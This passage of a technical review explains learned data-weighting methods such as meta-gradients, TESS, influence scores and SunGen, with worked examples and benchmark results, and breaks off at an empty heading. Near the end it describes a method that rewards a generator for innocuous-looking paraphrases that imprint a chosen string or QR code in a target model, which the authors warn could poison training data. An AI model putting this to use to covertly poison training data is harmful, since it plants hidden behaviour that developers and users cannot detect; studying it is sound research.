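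Adding synthetic dialogues also changed the weights of the real ones. In Car Dealer, 88 percent of the real dialogues that had a high weight without synthetic data kept it, and 36 percent of those with a low weight moved up to a high one. Verma and colleagues conclude that the synthetic data helped the method identify valuable real dialogues it had previously missed. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since weights learned in two separate runs would differ somewhat even on the same data.

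The changes in weight may have been small. Verma and colleagues describe two synthetic WebShop dialogues in detail. In one, the agent found and bought a suitable shirt. In the other, it clicked on a product that wasn't in the search results and ended up trying to buy the wrong item. The good dialogue's weight rose by 5.2 percent and the bad one's fell by 2.8 percent, so the good one counted only about 8 percent more than the bad one. If such differences are typical, they seem too small to explain rewards more than 50 percent higher on WebShop. Running BOOST with equal weights and phase 3 left in place would show how much of the gain comes from training on the held-out dialogues.

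## Why the weights collapse or stop discriminating

BOOST's weights may have changed too little to explain its results. With longer training, learned weights often have the opposite problem. A few samples receive most of the total weight, and the rest end up so close to zero that their ranking tells us little.

### How one sample takes most of the weight

When the weights must sum to a fixed total, a sample gains weight only if its alignment exceeds the weighted average $\bar a$. Each sample that gains weight raises $\bar a$, so the other samples need a higher alignment to gain weight.

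Suppose a batch has three samples with alignments $a_i$ of 1, 2 and 3, so all three help the learner. Each raw weight starts at 0.5. Every update adds $0.15\,(a_i-\bar a)/S$ to each raw weight, where $S$ is the sum of the raw weights, and sets any negative result to zero.

| Updates | Weight, alignment 1 | Weight, alignment 2 | Weight, alignment 3 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
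| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 2.67 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 2.87 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 3.00 |

The sample with an alignment of 2 is as useful at the end as it was at the start, but it loses all its weight because the average has risen above 2. The sum of the raw weights also falls, from 1.5 to 0.94.

Du and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of samples. If the alignments stay constant and one sample has the highest, that sample's share of the total weight approaches 1. This takes a finite time if raw weights can reach zero. It takes much longer if the output function keeps them above some positive floor, and cutting the other samples' combined share to 1 percent takes about a thousand times as long as cutting it to 10 percent.

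Real training doesn't go this far, for reasons that Du and colleagues also give. As the learner fits the top sample, that sample's gradient and alignment both shrink. The learner also changes between updates of the sample weights, so the alignments don't stay constant. And a weight network tends to give similar samples similar weights, which makes it hard to single out one of them. In their experiments, the largest weight in a batch of 64 or 256 images was between 5% and 25% of the total.

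If one of 64 samples holds a quarter of the weight and the other 63 share the rest equally, the sum of the squared shares is $0.25^2+63\times(0.75/63)^2=0.071$, so the effective sample size is only $1/0.071\approx14$. With a top share of a twentieth, it is 59, close to the full 64. A batch of 256 with a top share of a quarter has an effective size of only 15.5, so larger batches help only if the top share falls. Du and colleagues found that it did fall in larger batches, although the weights remained uneven even in batches of 1,024.

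*A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for mirror descent, an update rule that multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. If the learner and the weights train together, only a few samples keep a weight above zero, and the learner generalises worse because it has in effect trained on those few. The weights become sparsest when they change much faster than the learner. This is close to the case Du and colleagues analyse, because the alignments stay nearly constant if the learner barely changes. Updating the weights more slowly than the learner, as BOOST does, should therefore help. In BOOST's ablation, however, the benefit was within the noise.

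Another remedy is to control how the weights spread over the samples. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) adds a penalty on the weight distribution to its outer objective, which takes no extra passes through the language model. Any penalty that favours even weights does harm when a few samples deserve most of the weight. If most of a batch is wrong, for instance, the penalty makes the learner train more on the bad samples.

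### A noisy gradient for the weight network

Uneven weights also make it harder to train the weight network. Let $g_\phi$ be the gradient of the post-update loss with respect to $\phi$, computed on one random batch. Its signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{GSNR}=\frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}[g_\phi]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g_\phi-\mathbb{E}[g_\phi]\rVert^2\big]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible batches. The numerator measures the direction that the batches have in common, and the denominator measures how much they differ. If the ratio is very low, most of each update is noise, and the weight network needs many updates to make any progress. Du and colleagues found that the ratio for their weight network was roughly a tenth of the ratio for the learner.

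Part of the reason is the average $\bar a$, which enters the derivative for every sample. If alignments vary between samples with variance $\sigma^2$, regardless of their weights, then $\bar a$ has a variance of $\sigma^2$ divided by the effective sample size. In a batch of 64, reducing the effective size from 64 (equal weights) to 14 raises this variance from $\sigma^2/64$ to $\sigma^2/14$, a factor of 4.6. The next batch has a different top sample, so $\bar a$ may jump and shift the derivatives for all the other samples. The general fall in the raw weights adds to the problem, because the formula divides by $S$ and a small change in one weight then has a larger effect.

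Du and colleagues recommend larger batches. Their theory gives this limited support, because they derive only an upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, and the ratio itself need not rise when the limit rises with batch size. Their measurements are better evidence, because the ratio did rise with batch size. They also trained their image classifier with three batch sizes and recorded its accuracy.

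| Batch size | Average | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS, trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 73.75 | 81.81 | 85.01 | 71.16 |
| 256 | 72.68 | 81.64 | 84.68 | 67.32 |
| 64 | 70.96 | 81.82 | 80.27 | 64.40 |
| Equal weights | 68.26 | 70.13 | 78.52 | 60.08 |

Changing the batch size had no effect on Waterbirds but shifted the result on PACS with photographs by nearly seven points. At a batch size of 64, the average gain over equal weights was about half that at 1,024, and the method did no better than the best heuristic, which reached 70.86 percent.

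Some of the improvement may come from the change in the learner's own batch size rather than from better weights. The learner trains on the same batches as the weight network, and Du and colleagues report only one result for equal weights. Their method also draws as many held-out samples as training samples, so a larger batch gives a steadier estimate of the real gradient, at least when the held-out set is large enough to fill the batch.

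Increasing the batch size from 256, which fits on one GPU, to 1,024 adds about one point of accuracy but requires holding roughly four times as many images in memory. When Du and colleagues split a large batch across several GPUs, they add up the raw weights on all of them before dividing, so every weight is still divided by the total for the whole batch. To save memory, they suggest gradient accumulation, which processes several small batches one after another and averages their gradients, but they did not test it. This would reduce the noise, but if the weights in each small batch were divided by that batch's own sum, each sample would still be weighted relative to only a few others.

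### Losing the signal when the real loss is low

Weights can also fail without any competition between samples. The proof by Zhang and colleagues that learned weights separate right labels from wrong ones applies to the early part of training. Their full theorem describes three phases:

1. In the early phase, the weights of correctly labelled samples rise from ½ to 1, and those of mislabelled samples fall from ½ to 0.
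2. In the filtering phase, the weights stay there while the learner fits the correctly labelled samples and its error on the held-out set shrinks.
3. In the post-filtering phase, the error on the held-out set is so small that the theorem no longer guarantees a weight of zero for mislabelled samples.

This happens because alignment depends on the learner's errors. If $u_i$ is the error on training sample $i$ (the output minus the label) and $u_j$ is the error on held-out sample $j$, their alignment is $u_i\,u_j\,K(x_i,x_j)$, where $K$ measures how similar the two inputs are to the learner. Every error has size 1 at the start. Once the held-out errors shrink to 0.01, the alignment is about 99 percent smaller, and small effects that the theory neglects can determine its sign.

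By then, the learner gives the correct output for a mislabelled sample too. If the sample's label is $-1$ and the output is close to $+1$, the error is close to 2, twice its initial size. Even a small weight on this sample pulls the learner noticeably toward the wrong label. Dividing the weights by their sum makes this worse because it turns a tiny alignment of the wrong sign into a weight of normal size.

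The theorem requires the same assumptions as the result for early training, above all very wide, fully connected layers and a $K$ that separates the two classes. Zhang and colleagues also assume that each held-out error settles on one sign, which lets them extend the filtering phase until all these errors are small. The guarantee ends when the errors reach the order of $\eta+d^{-1/4}$, where $\eta$ is the learner's step size and $d$ is the number of units per layer. The second term shrinks slowly as $d$ grows and is still 0.1 with 10,000 units per layer.

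The weights can still behave well when a guarantee no longer holds. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network to tell two handwritten digits apart, the weights of mislabelled images drifted only slightly and slowly away from zero. They saw a much larger decline when they trained Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with wrong labels. The table gives its accuracy in percent after the best pass through the data and after the last one. "Random" label errors are spread across all classes, while "skewed" errors always replace an affected class with the same other class.

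| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Meta-Weight-Net, best pass | Meta-Weight-Net, last pass | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 87.0 | 91.2 | 85.8 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 78.2 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% skewed | 85.0 | 88.6 | 77.8 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% random | 58.7 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 42.5 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 65.4 |
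| CIFAR-100, 40% skewed | 42.7 | 53.4 | 45.3 | 73.2 |

Meta-Weight-Net lost between 4.5 and 11.7 points by the end of training, and on CIFAR-10 it finished below ordinary training in all three tests. The vanishing signal may not be the only cause. Meta-Weight-Net's only input is the training loss, which no longer reveals a wrong label once the learner has memorised it.

### Replacing the alignment with feature similarity

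The last column of the table shows a replacement for the meta-gradient that Zhang and colleagues designed to avoid the vanishing signal. It keeps the idea that a training sample should agree with similar trusted samples, but doesn't use the learner's errors. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It takes the learner's internal description of the image from the layer before the output, and subtracts the average description of the held-out images.
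2. It computes the dot product of this description with that of every held-out image, treated in the same way, and averages the products within each class.
3. It subtracts the second-highest class average from all the products, so that only the most similar class remains positive on average.
4. It keeps the sign of the products for held-out images with the same label as the training image, and reverses the sign for the others, which also count for less.
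5. It adds up the results and moves the image's weight in that direction, between 0 and 1.

An image whose label matches its most similar class gets a positive sum. (The published pseudocode subtracts the sum from the weight, which would lower the weights of correctly labelled images. This seems to be a misprint, since it contradicts the theory.) The sum does not shrink as the learner improves, and the program doesn't need to differentiate through an update.

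With 2,000 trusted images, this method beat every competing method in five of the six tests and came within 0.3 points of the best one in the sixth. Its largest advantage was on CIFAR-100 with skewed labels, where the best competitor, FINE, reached 61.7 percent. On Clothing1M, this method reached 74.2 percent, compared with 73.3 for the best competitor. Some of the competing methods, including FINE, don't use trusted labels, so part of the advantage probably comes from having those labels.

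The method is also narrower than the meta-gradient, because it checks whether a label fits the image but not whether the learner can still learn from that example. This check suits machine-made labels for a fixed set of classes. Generated text and imagined transitions have no such classes, so the method would need a different test of agreement for them.

### Rankings that get worse with training

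Developers often use learned weights to rank samples and discard the lowest. The many small weights matter more for this than the few large ones, but competition between weights makes the small ones less reliable. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* observes that when most weights approach zero, their order becomes unreliable, which makes it hard to select a fixed share of a large pool.

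Du and colleagues studied this problem in their later paper, using the two models of the penalty method. Let $\Delta_i=\ell_i(\psi)-\ell_i(\theta)$ be the amount by which the loss on sample $i$ is lower for $\theta$, the model that also trains on the held-out set. If a weight network gives every sample its own normalised weight $p_i$, ScaleBiO's objective for the weights is to maximise

$$\sum_i p_i\,\Delta_i.$$

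With fixed models, a weight again rises only if $\Delta_i$ exceeds the weighted average, so the sample with the largest gap eventually ends up with all the weight. In a small simulation by Du and colleagues, one of the better samples first gained weight and later lost it. Stopping at the right time would give a good ranking, but finding that time takes a lot of trial and error.

Their alternative is called TESS, for Transferable Example Scoring and Selection. It trains $\psi$ and $\theta$ with equal sample weights, freezes both and computes $\Delta_i$ for every training sample. The weight network $s_\phi$ then learns to predict these numbers by minimising

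$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(s_\phi(x_i)-\Delta_i\big)^2.$$

Every sample now has its own target, so a high score for one doesn't push down the others.

To compare the two objectives, Du and colleagues mixed 2,575 school mathematics problems with 1,125 harmful dialogues, and used 100 harmful requests with polite refusals as the held-out set. They measured what share of the harmful dialogues were among the 1,125 samples with the lowest weights. Random weights would give a share of about 30 percent. With the weighted objective, the share first rose and then fell to around 60 percent, while most of the weights shrank toward zero. With TESS, the share was 98.58 percent, and 97.96 percent in a second mixture that the weight network had not seen in training.

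Training TESS with the weighted objective also gave a good ranking at first and a worse one later. This is strong evidence that the objective causes the decline, since the two language models were fixed and only the weight network was being trained. The task is easy, though, because mathematics problems look nothing like harmful dialogues.

### Shortcuts and new data

A weight network can also rank its own training data well by relying on a shortcut that fails on new data. Du and colleagues tested this by adding three artificial inputs to every sample in the mixture. These inputs helped distinguish mathematics from harmful dialogues in the training data, but this relationship was reversed in the new data. Late in training, TESS still found 85 percent of the harmful dialogues in the new data. With the weighted objective, the figure was 46 percent for the fixed models and 32 percent for ScaleBiO,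 which trains its models and the weight network together. Both weighted-objective figures had been above 70 percent early on, so the network came to depend more on the shortcut as training continued, while TESS improved.

Du and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a linear weight network with one easy and one hard input feature, where the easy feature has the larger covariance with $\Delta_i$. Under the weighted objective, the gradient always favours the easy feature by at least as much as before, however much the network already relies on it. Under regression, the gradient shrinks as the predictions approach their targets, so the difference between the features shrinks too.

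The theorem describes how fast each coefficient changes, but it doesn't show how much the final ranking depends on the shortcut. If the two features are uncorrelated and both coefficients start at zero, each objective keeps the coefficients in proportion to the two covariances. The two objectives' scores then differ only in scale and offset, so they rank the samples identically. Regression more likely helps by giving the network a point at which to stop. The weighted objective keeps pushing the scores apart until the sigmoid flattens out and differences due to weaker features disappear.

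The safety tests on chat models give better support. They measure how well a method finds harmful data in Alpaca or Dolly, two public sets of instructions and answers. A higher rate of compliance with harmful requests means the method was better at finding it. The best fixed rule gave 42.6 percent, compared with 29.3 percent for random samples. TESS reached 53.6 percent when it scored the dataset it had trained on, and 48.5 percent when it scored the other dataset. Weight networks trained with the objectives of ScaleBiO and SEAL reached only 23.9 and 25.8 percent on the other dataset, worse than random selection.

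On Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models, Du and colleagues changed only the weight network's loss. Replacing regression with the weighted objective lowered the rate from 59.2 to 37.6 percent on the dataset used for training, and from 53.5 to 28.9 percent on the other. Ranking the samples directly by $\Delta_i$, without a weight network, gave 41.0 percent. The network therefore did better than direct ranking by the measured gaps it had learned to predict, probably because the gaps are noisy and the network averages over similar samples.

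Next, they used TESS to choose training data for mathematics and programming. The weight network was trained on 50,000 instructions and then scored a pool of about 197,000, from which they picked between 1,000 and 20,000 to fine-tune Llama-2-7B. The average score on the two tasks was 26.46 percent, compared with 21.54 for random selection and 24.51 for the best fixed rule. Nearly all of the gain over random selection came from mathematics, where the score rose from 15.2 to 23.9 percent. In programming it rose from 27.9 to 29.1, or fewer than two of the 148 test problems. The held-out set contained 1,000 problems for mathematics but only 16 for programming, which may partly explain why programming improved less.

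TESS took 13.4 hours, compared with 59.8 for ScaleBiO and 39.6 for SEAL with a separate weight for each sample. TESS was faster mostly because it can score new data, while the other two had to train on the whole pool, about four times as many samples. Per training sample, ScaleBiO took only slightly longer than TESS, and SEAL took less time. TESS also needed 156.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 188.2 for ScaleBiO, because it trains its models one after another. Training the weight network with a language model of half a billion parameters instead of 7 billion was about six times faster and kept roughly 80 percent of the compliance rate in the safety tests.

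In return, TESS gives up part of the bilevel problem, because it measures the gaps once, with equal weights, and never checks what happens after the weights change. In the earlier example with samples at 9.8, 10.1 and 4 and a real average of 10, equal weights give 7.97. Training on real data raises the learner's estimate, so 9.8 and 10.1 both get good scores and 4 gets a bad one. The exact solution discarded the accurate 9.8 and gave 4 a small weight to match the real average exactly. TESS's cruder scores seem better for choosing data that people will use again.

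### A small held-out set

Every method so far judges the weights by held-out loss, so the weights can be only as good as the held-out set. Du and colleagues tested this in their first paper by cutting the set to five images per class on Waterbirds, CelebA and Texture. Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes each, so their sets shrank to ten images, from 1,439 and 500 respectively. Average accuracy fell from 65.40 to 61.48 percent. Equal weights gave about 57.8 percent, so the smaller set removed roughly half of the gain over equal weights. The best heuristic fell further, from 63.3 to 58.6 percent, and Meta-Weight-Net did slightly worse than equal weights.

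A small held-out set produces poor weights because its samples differ by chance from the distribution they represent. Suppose real values average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the learner is a single number $\theta$ with a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. Weights that minimise the held-out loss will bring the learner to the average of the $M$ held-out values, which typically differs from 10 by $2/\sqrt{M}$. The expected excess loss is therefore $2/M$, or 0.2 with ten held-out samples and 0.002 with a thousand. Optimising the weights more thoroughly can't reduce this error and may cause it, since stopping a little early might keep the learner from reaching the held-out average.

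*Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) derives the same dependence on $M$ for a much wider class of problems. Its bound on the difference between the expected loss on new data and the loss on the held-out set shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. The bound also grows with the number of updates to the weights and, for neural networks, exponentially with the number of learner updates between them. This suggests a disadvantage of long horizons, though such a bound is a poor guide to the actual size of the error. Too few updates are also a problem, because they leave the weights far from the best ones.

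Experiments show the same pattern. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) learned 2,000 separate sample weights from only 1,000 held-out images, and the generalisation error depended on the numbers of inner and outer updates as the theory predicts. *On the Stability and Generalization of First-order Bilevel Minimax Optimization* (2026) reports that, in a related kind of problem, too many updates lowered the error on the held-out set but raised it on the test set, which is the classic sign of overfitting. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026), test error rose after about 3,000 outer updates with 32 inner updates each, and was also higher with a held-out set of only 500 samples.

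A third set of real samples can show when to stop training, as the 100 extra comparisons did for the reward models of Driss and colleagues, but it has to come from the same scarce real data. A weight network with few parameters also helps, because it can't adjust each sample's weight to suit a particular held-out image. It helps less if its inputs describe the held-out set, as many of Du and colleagues' 26 inputs do. With five images per class, the class centres and nearest neighbours that these inputs rely on are poor estimates.

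### An unrepresentative held-out set

Collecting more held-out samples doesn't help if they don't represent the real cases. Suppose half of all real cases average 8 and the other half average 12, so the overall average is 10. A held-out set that takes nine tenths of its samples from the upper group averages 11.6, and a larger set collected in the same way only brings the learner closer to 11.6. Accurate samples from the lower group will lose weight because they pull the learner away from that target.

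This error is hard to notice during training. The held-out loss goes down, the weights may be well spread, and the learner will also do well on a third set drawn from the same source as the held-out set. A larger batch or a regression target won't correct the error, since the weights are still trained to lower the same held-out loss. To find it, a developer has to test the learner separately on each group it will serve, including groups with few examples in the held-out set.

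## How this differs from other ways of weighting data

Meta-gradients adjust the weights only to reduce the loss on a held-out set, so a skewed set produces poor weights. Other methods weight a sample by properties such as how typical it is of real data, how hard it is to learn or which source it came from, and several of these methods need no real data.

### How likely a sample is in reality

Importance weighting gives each generated sample the ratio of two probability densities,

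$$w(x,y)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x,y)}.$$

If a generator produces some kind of sample twice as often as it occurs in reality, every sample of that kind gets a weight of one half. The weighted loss on generated data then equals, on average, the unweighted loss on real data. Each weight is the ratio of a sample's real frequency to its generated frequency. This ratio does not depend on the learner's parameters $\theta$, so the weight stays the same as the learner changes.

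Importance weighting can give very different weights from the meta-gradient. Take the earlier samples at 1.2, $-1$ and 3, with a learner that starts at 0 and should reach 1. Suppose real values follow a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the generator produces every value in this range equally often. The samples at 3 and $-1$ are equally far from 1, so importance weighting gives each a share of 0.11, and the sample at 1.2 gets 0.78. At $\theta=0$, the rule of Ren and colleagues gave the sample at 3 a share of 0.71 and the one at $-1$ nothing. With importance weights, the learner passes 1 on the nineteenth update instead of the fifth. But those weights don't have to reverse once it passes 1, and with many generated samples, the weighted average of the samples would settle at 1.

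Importance weighting, which weights each sample by the ratio of its real density to its generated density, is only useful if the generator can produce everything that occurs in reality. No weight can supply a word that generated textbooks never contain. If the generator makes some real kind of sample 50 times too rarely, the few examples get a weight of 50 each, and the result depends heavily on them. For images and text, nobody knows either density, so people often estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell real samples from generated ones. If the classifier saw equal numbers of both and gives a sample a probability $c$ of being real, the estimated ratio is $c/(1-c)$. The classifier may rely on traces of the generator that have no bearing on the task, which would lower the weight of useful samples. In Du and colleagues' image tests, importance weighting did worse than equal weights.

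### How a sample affects a target loss

Influence scores are much closer relatives of the meta-gradient. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, which follows how the loss on a test example changes whenever training uses a given sample. One update on sample $i$ lowers that loss by about $\eta\,\gamma\cdot g_i$. A practical version adds up these products over a few saved checkpoints $c$ of the learner:

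$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_c \eta_c\;\gamma(\theta_c)\cdot g_i(\theta_c).$$

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

With one checkpoint, the TracIn score is the gradient alignment times the step size. The one-step meta-gradient is the negative of this score, except for a small difference from evaluating $\gamma$ after the trial update. Over longer stretches of training, the two differ more because TracIn leaves out the factors $I-\eta H$ that account for later updates.

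*LESS* (2024) adapts TracIn to choosing instructions for fine-tuning language models. As *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes it, LESS computes the gradient on every target example and the step that Adam would take on every candidate at each checkpoint. It compresses both with a random projection, takes the cosine of the angle between them, and adds up the cosines over the checkpoints. The cosine ignores the magnitude of the gradients. Without this normalization, the score would heavily favour short instructions. According to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), training on the 5 percent of the data that LESS ranks highest can beat training on all of it.

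Influence functions measure how a small change in a sample's weight would alter the fully trained model. Their formula is the implicit derivative, $-\gamma^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$, evaluated at equal weights. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between how influence functions and the one-step score rank samples. They used a small clothing classifier whose training has a single best solution, so they could calculate the quantities involved accurately and rule out poor approximation as the cause. Ranking samples by their effect after five updates gave much the same order as ranking them by their effect after one. The rankings changed considerably when Li and colleagues measured the classifier's raw output for the correct class instead of its loss.

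Influence scores differ from learned weights mainly in that a program usually calculates the scores once and then selects its data, whereas the meta-gradient loop keeps recalculating them. In the three-sample example, the alignments at $\theta=0$ are 1.2, $-1$ and 3. A program that scored the samples there and discarded the one with a negative score would train on 1.2 and 3. The learner would settle at 2.1, with a real loss of 0.605, worse than the 0.5 it had before training. With equal weights, it would settle at 1.07, with a loss of 0.002. The meta-gradient loop starts with the same scores, but their signs reverse once the learner passes 1.

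Scoring at the end of training has a different problem, which is that it can underestimate the effect of removing a sample. With equal weights the learner ends at 1.07, and the influence function predicts that removing the sample at 3 would lower this value by 0.64. Retraining without the sample lowers it by 0.97. The prediction is too small because the formula still includes the removed sample's share of the curvature. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) reports more generally that influence functions often capture the kind of change but significantly underestimate its size, especially in high dimensions. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effects of reweighting or filtering.

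A meta-gradient can also serve as a one-time score. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes MAGIC, which differentiates through a whole training run with all samples weighted equally. It predicts the effect of removing any set of samples by adding up their derivatives, and its predictions have been nearly perfect. This suggests that much of the trouble with influence functions comes from ignoring how the model was trained. But a linear prediction should be most reliable near equal weights, and keeping only 5 percent of the data moves the weights very far from equal. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* instead recalculates the derivatives after each change of weights, and its learned weights beat TRAK and the other one-time scores. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of recalculating, because the competing methods also had to keep or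 discard each sample whole.

### How hard a sample is

Loss-based rules need neither real data nor a second derivative. Curriculum learning, for instance, starts with easy samples and adds harder ones later. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FOSSIL*, combine several such ideas in one formula for the weight of sample $i$ at time $t$:

$$w_i(t)=\frac{1}{K\,p(y_i)}\;e^{-d_i/T_t}\;\big(1-\gamma_t\,[i\text{ is augmented}]\big)\;\min\!\Big(1,\frac{t}{t_{\text{warm}}}\Big).$$

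$K$ is the number of classes, $p(y_i)$ is the share of the data in the sample's class, and $d_i$ is the sample's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. The bracket is 1 for augmented samples and 0 for original ones, and here $\gamma_t$ is a penalty between 0 and 1. The last factor raises all the weights together at the start, much like a growing step size.

With two classes, a class that makes up a tenth of the data gets a first factor of 5, and the other class gets 0.56. A penalty of 0.3 reduces the weight of every augmented sample by 30 percent, whether or not the sample is accurate. The temperature $T_t$ controls the curriculum. A sample of difficulty 0.8 has a second factor of 0.20 when $T_t=0.5$ and 0.67 when $T_t=2$, so the temperature must rise for hard samples to gain weight. Cha and colleagues state the opposite in one of their lemmas, which seems to be a mistake.

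On artificial data in which one class was nine times as common as the other, the formula reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 83 percent, while ordinary training and Meta-Weight-Net both reached 81. The standard deviations over eight runs were 3 to 4 points, so the advantage is modest, but the handwritten rule did at least as well as the learned one here, which is plausible when the developer knows in advance what is wrong with the data. The faults in generated data are often unknown, and you can't tell a mislabeled example from a valuable hard one by difficulty alone.

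### Which source it came from

Developers of language models more often weight whole sources, or domains, such as web pages, books and code. DoReMi trains a small proxy model and gives more weight to the domains where it lags furthest behind a reference model. The full-size model then trains on that fixed mixture. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a software framework for running such methods under the same conditions and compares DoReMi with ODM, which adjusts the mixture during training according to the current losses. With either method, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did better in general knowledge and in predicting text than with the default proportions, whether it trained on 6 or 30 billion tokens. Among the other successors to DoReMi that the paper lists, DoGE and RegMix set the mixture before training, and Aioli adjusts it during training.

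A handful of domain weights is easy to estimate and transfer to a larger model. But a high loss is as ambiguous for a domain as for a single sample, so a domain full of garbled machine-written text could get too much weight. This weakness comes from the signal, not the coarse weights, since ScaleBiO also learns one weight per source but sets it using held-out data.

### Whether it looks good

A filter or a judge model rates the sample itself. This takes little compute, works on new data and requires no access to the learner's gradients. It can also catch faults that a held-out loss would not reveal. For example, if the held-out set contains only mathematics problems, a harmful dialogue may have a gradient alignment near zero, so its weight would barely fall.

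Data quality is hard to judge because, as Wu finds, it has no agreed definition. Most studies use it to mean correctness or cleanness, some include diversity, and others treat diversity as separate. None of these definitions depends on what a particular learner still has to learn, which may be why Claude Opus 4.8's judgments failed to improve Verma and colleagues' car negotiators.

### Learning weights without human labels

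*Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2022) keeps the bilevel problem but removes the need for human-labelled data. In its method, SunGen, the language model GPT2-XL generates texts for given labels, such as a negative film review, and a much smaller classifier learns from them. Many of the texts don't match their labels. The set used to evaluate the weights is also synthetic and contains the same kinds of errors.

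To make this work, SunGen uses a different loss on that set, proportional to the probability the classifier gives to all labels other than the stated one. Added up over every possible label, this loss is a constant $C$. Suppose there are two labels and 30 percent of them are wrong, regardless of the text. If $\ell$ is the loss for the correct label, the expected loss on the faulty data is

$$0.7\,\ell+0.3\,(C-\ell)=0.3\,C+0.4\,\ell,$$

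which is lowest for the same classifier as $\ell$ itself. Networks are hard to train directly on losses of this kind, so SunGen uses it only to learn the weights and trains the classifier on the ordinary loss.

Gao and colleagues tested SunGen on eight text classification tasks. Average accuracy rose from 74.4 to 81.6 percent for a classifier with 7 million parameters, and from 83.2 to 86.0 percent for a pretrained one with 66 million. They also learned weights using human-labelled data and the ordinary loss, and on four tasks SunGen beat this version or came within half a point of it. Meta-Weight-Net, which also had to use the synthetic set, was slightly less accurate than equal weighting on film reviews, so SunGen's special loss probably matters.

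The texts most likely to be labelled correctly did not always get the highest weights. On Yelp reviews, a strong classifier agreed with 85 percent of the labels among the 10,000 texts with the highest weights, compared with 94 percent over the unfiltered data. Gao and colleagues explain that the most clearly correct texts may be redundant or too simple. Discarding texts on which the classifier had low confidence helped on film reviews but lowered accuracy on Amazon reviews from 80.5 to 70.4 percent.

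SunGen replaces trusted data with an assumption about the errors. The equation above requires the errors to be spread evenly and wrong labels to be in the minority. If the generator mislabelled 60 percent of ironic reviews, the loss on the synthetic set would favour the wrong label for irony, and this could not be detected from the data. The theory also assumes that the density ratio of real to synthetic data exists, so that some set of weights can recover the real distribution. According to its theorem, the method finds unique weights, but the assumptions only make the classifier unique. Different weights can produce the same classifier, as with the three samples whose weighted average had to be 10.

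### Weights for single tokens

*K2-Horizon* argued that strict filtering discards thousands of sound tokens because of one false line in a document. MetaOPD, a method Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids this by weighting each token of the student's answers separately.

Earlier methods weight tokens by fixed rules. The strongest of these on average, TIP, uses the disagreement between student and teacher. On the six mathematics benchmarks, the larger student scored about a point higher with TIP than with equal weights, and about another point higher with learned weights. The student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 16.0 percent with equal weights, 17.1 with TIP and 18.0 with learned weights. Learned weights made a larger difference to the share of problems that the student solved at least once in eight attempts, which rose from 40.4 to 46.8 percent for the larger student.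 Outside mathematics the methods differed little, with an average over five scores of 36.4 for learned weights and 35.9 for both TIP and equal weights.

TIP's result also suggests that the outer loss, measured after the update, is only a rough guide to better answers. In a separate experiment, TIP lowered the loss on the reference solutions barely more than equal weights did, yet it gained a point on the benchmarks. The reference solutions came from the same training set as the student's questions, with overlap allowed, so they don't test whether the student can solve new problems.

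### Rewarding the generator

Weights can only choose among the samples that a generator has already produced. Thrush and colleagues use the meta-gradient to change the generator. Their method, published in April 2026, trains a target model on a set of generated texts with every weight equal to 1, then measures some property $\Phi$ of the trained model. The reward for text $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=1}.$$

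Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to produce texts with a high reward. Without the derivative, each training run would yield only one reward for the whole set of texts. Thrush and colleagues prove that rewarding each text separately gives nearly the same update to the generator if the target model trains with plain gradient descent in large batches and small steps.

In most experiments, the generator was told only to paraphrase English Wikipedia articles. When $\Phi$ rewarded a low loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian text, the generator learned to paraphrase in that language, although no prompt mentioned translation. Rewards based on similarity to the target texts or on a language classifier's output did not reliably produce this behavior. With another reward, the generator learned to output a particular string of 32 random characters.

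With a single step of training, Adam worked and plain gradient descent failed, as in the test with the picture of the number 67. For one step of plain gradient descent, the reward equals TracIn's gradient dot product, so scores of that kind may be misleading for models trained with Adam.

The method takes a lot of computation. To imprint a scannable QR code on GPT-2's parameters, the generator wrote about 98,000 paraphrases in each of 200 rounds, almost 20 million in all. Thrush and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the same technique to poison training data. In the test with the number 67, the texts still looked like normal paraphrases of Wikipedia, so a judge that rates only how a text reads would probably accept them.

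### Weights on a learner that can fit everything

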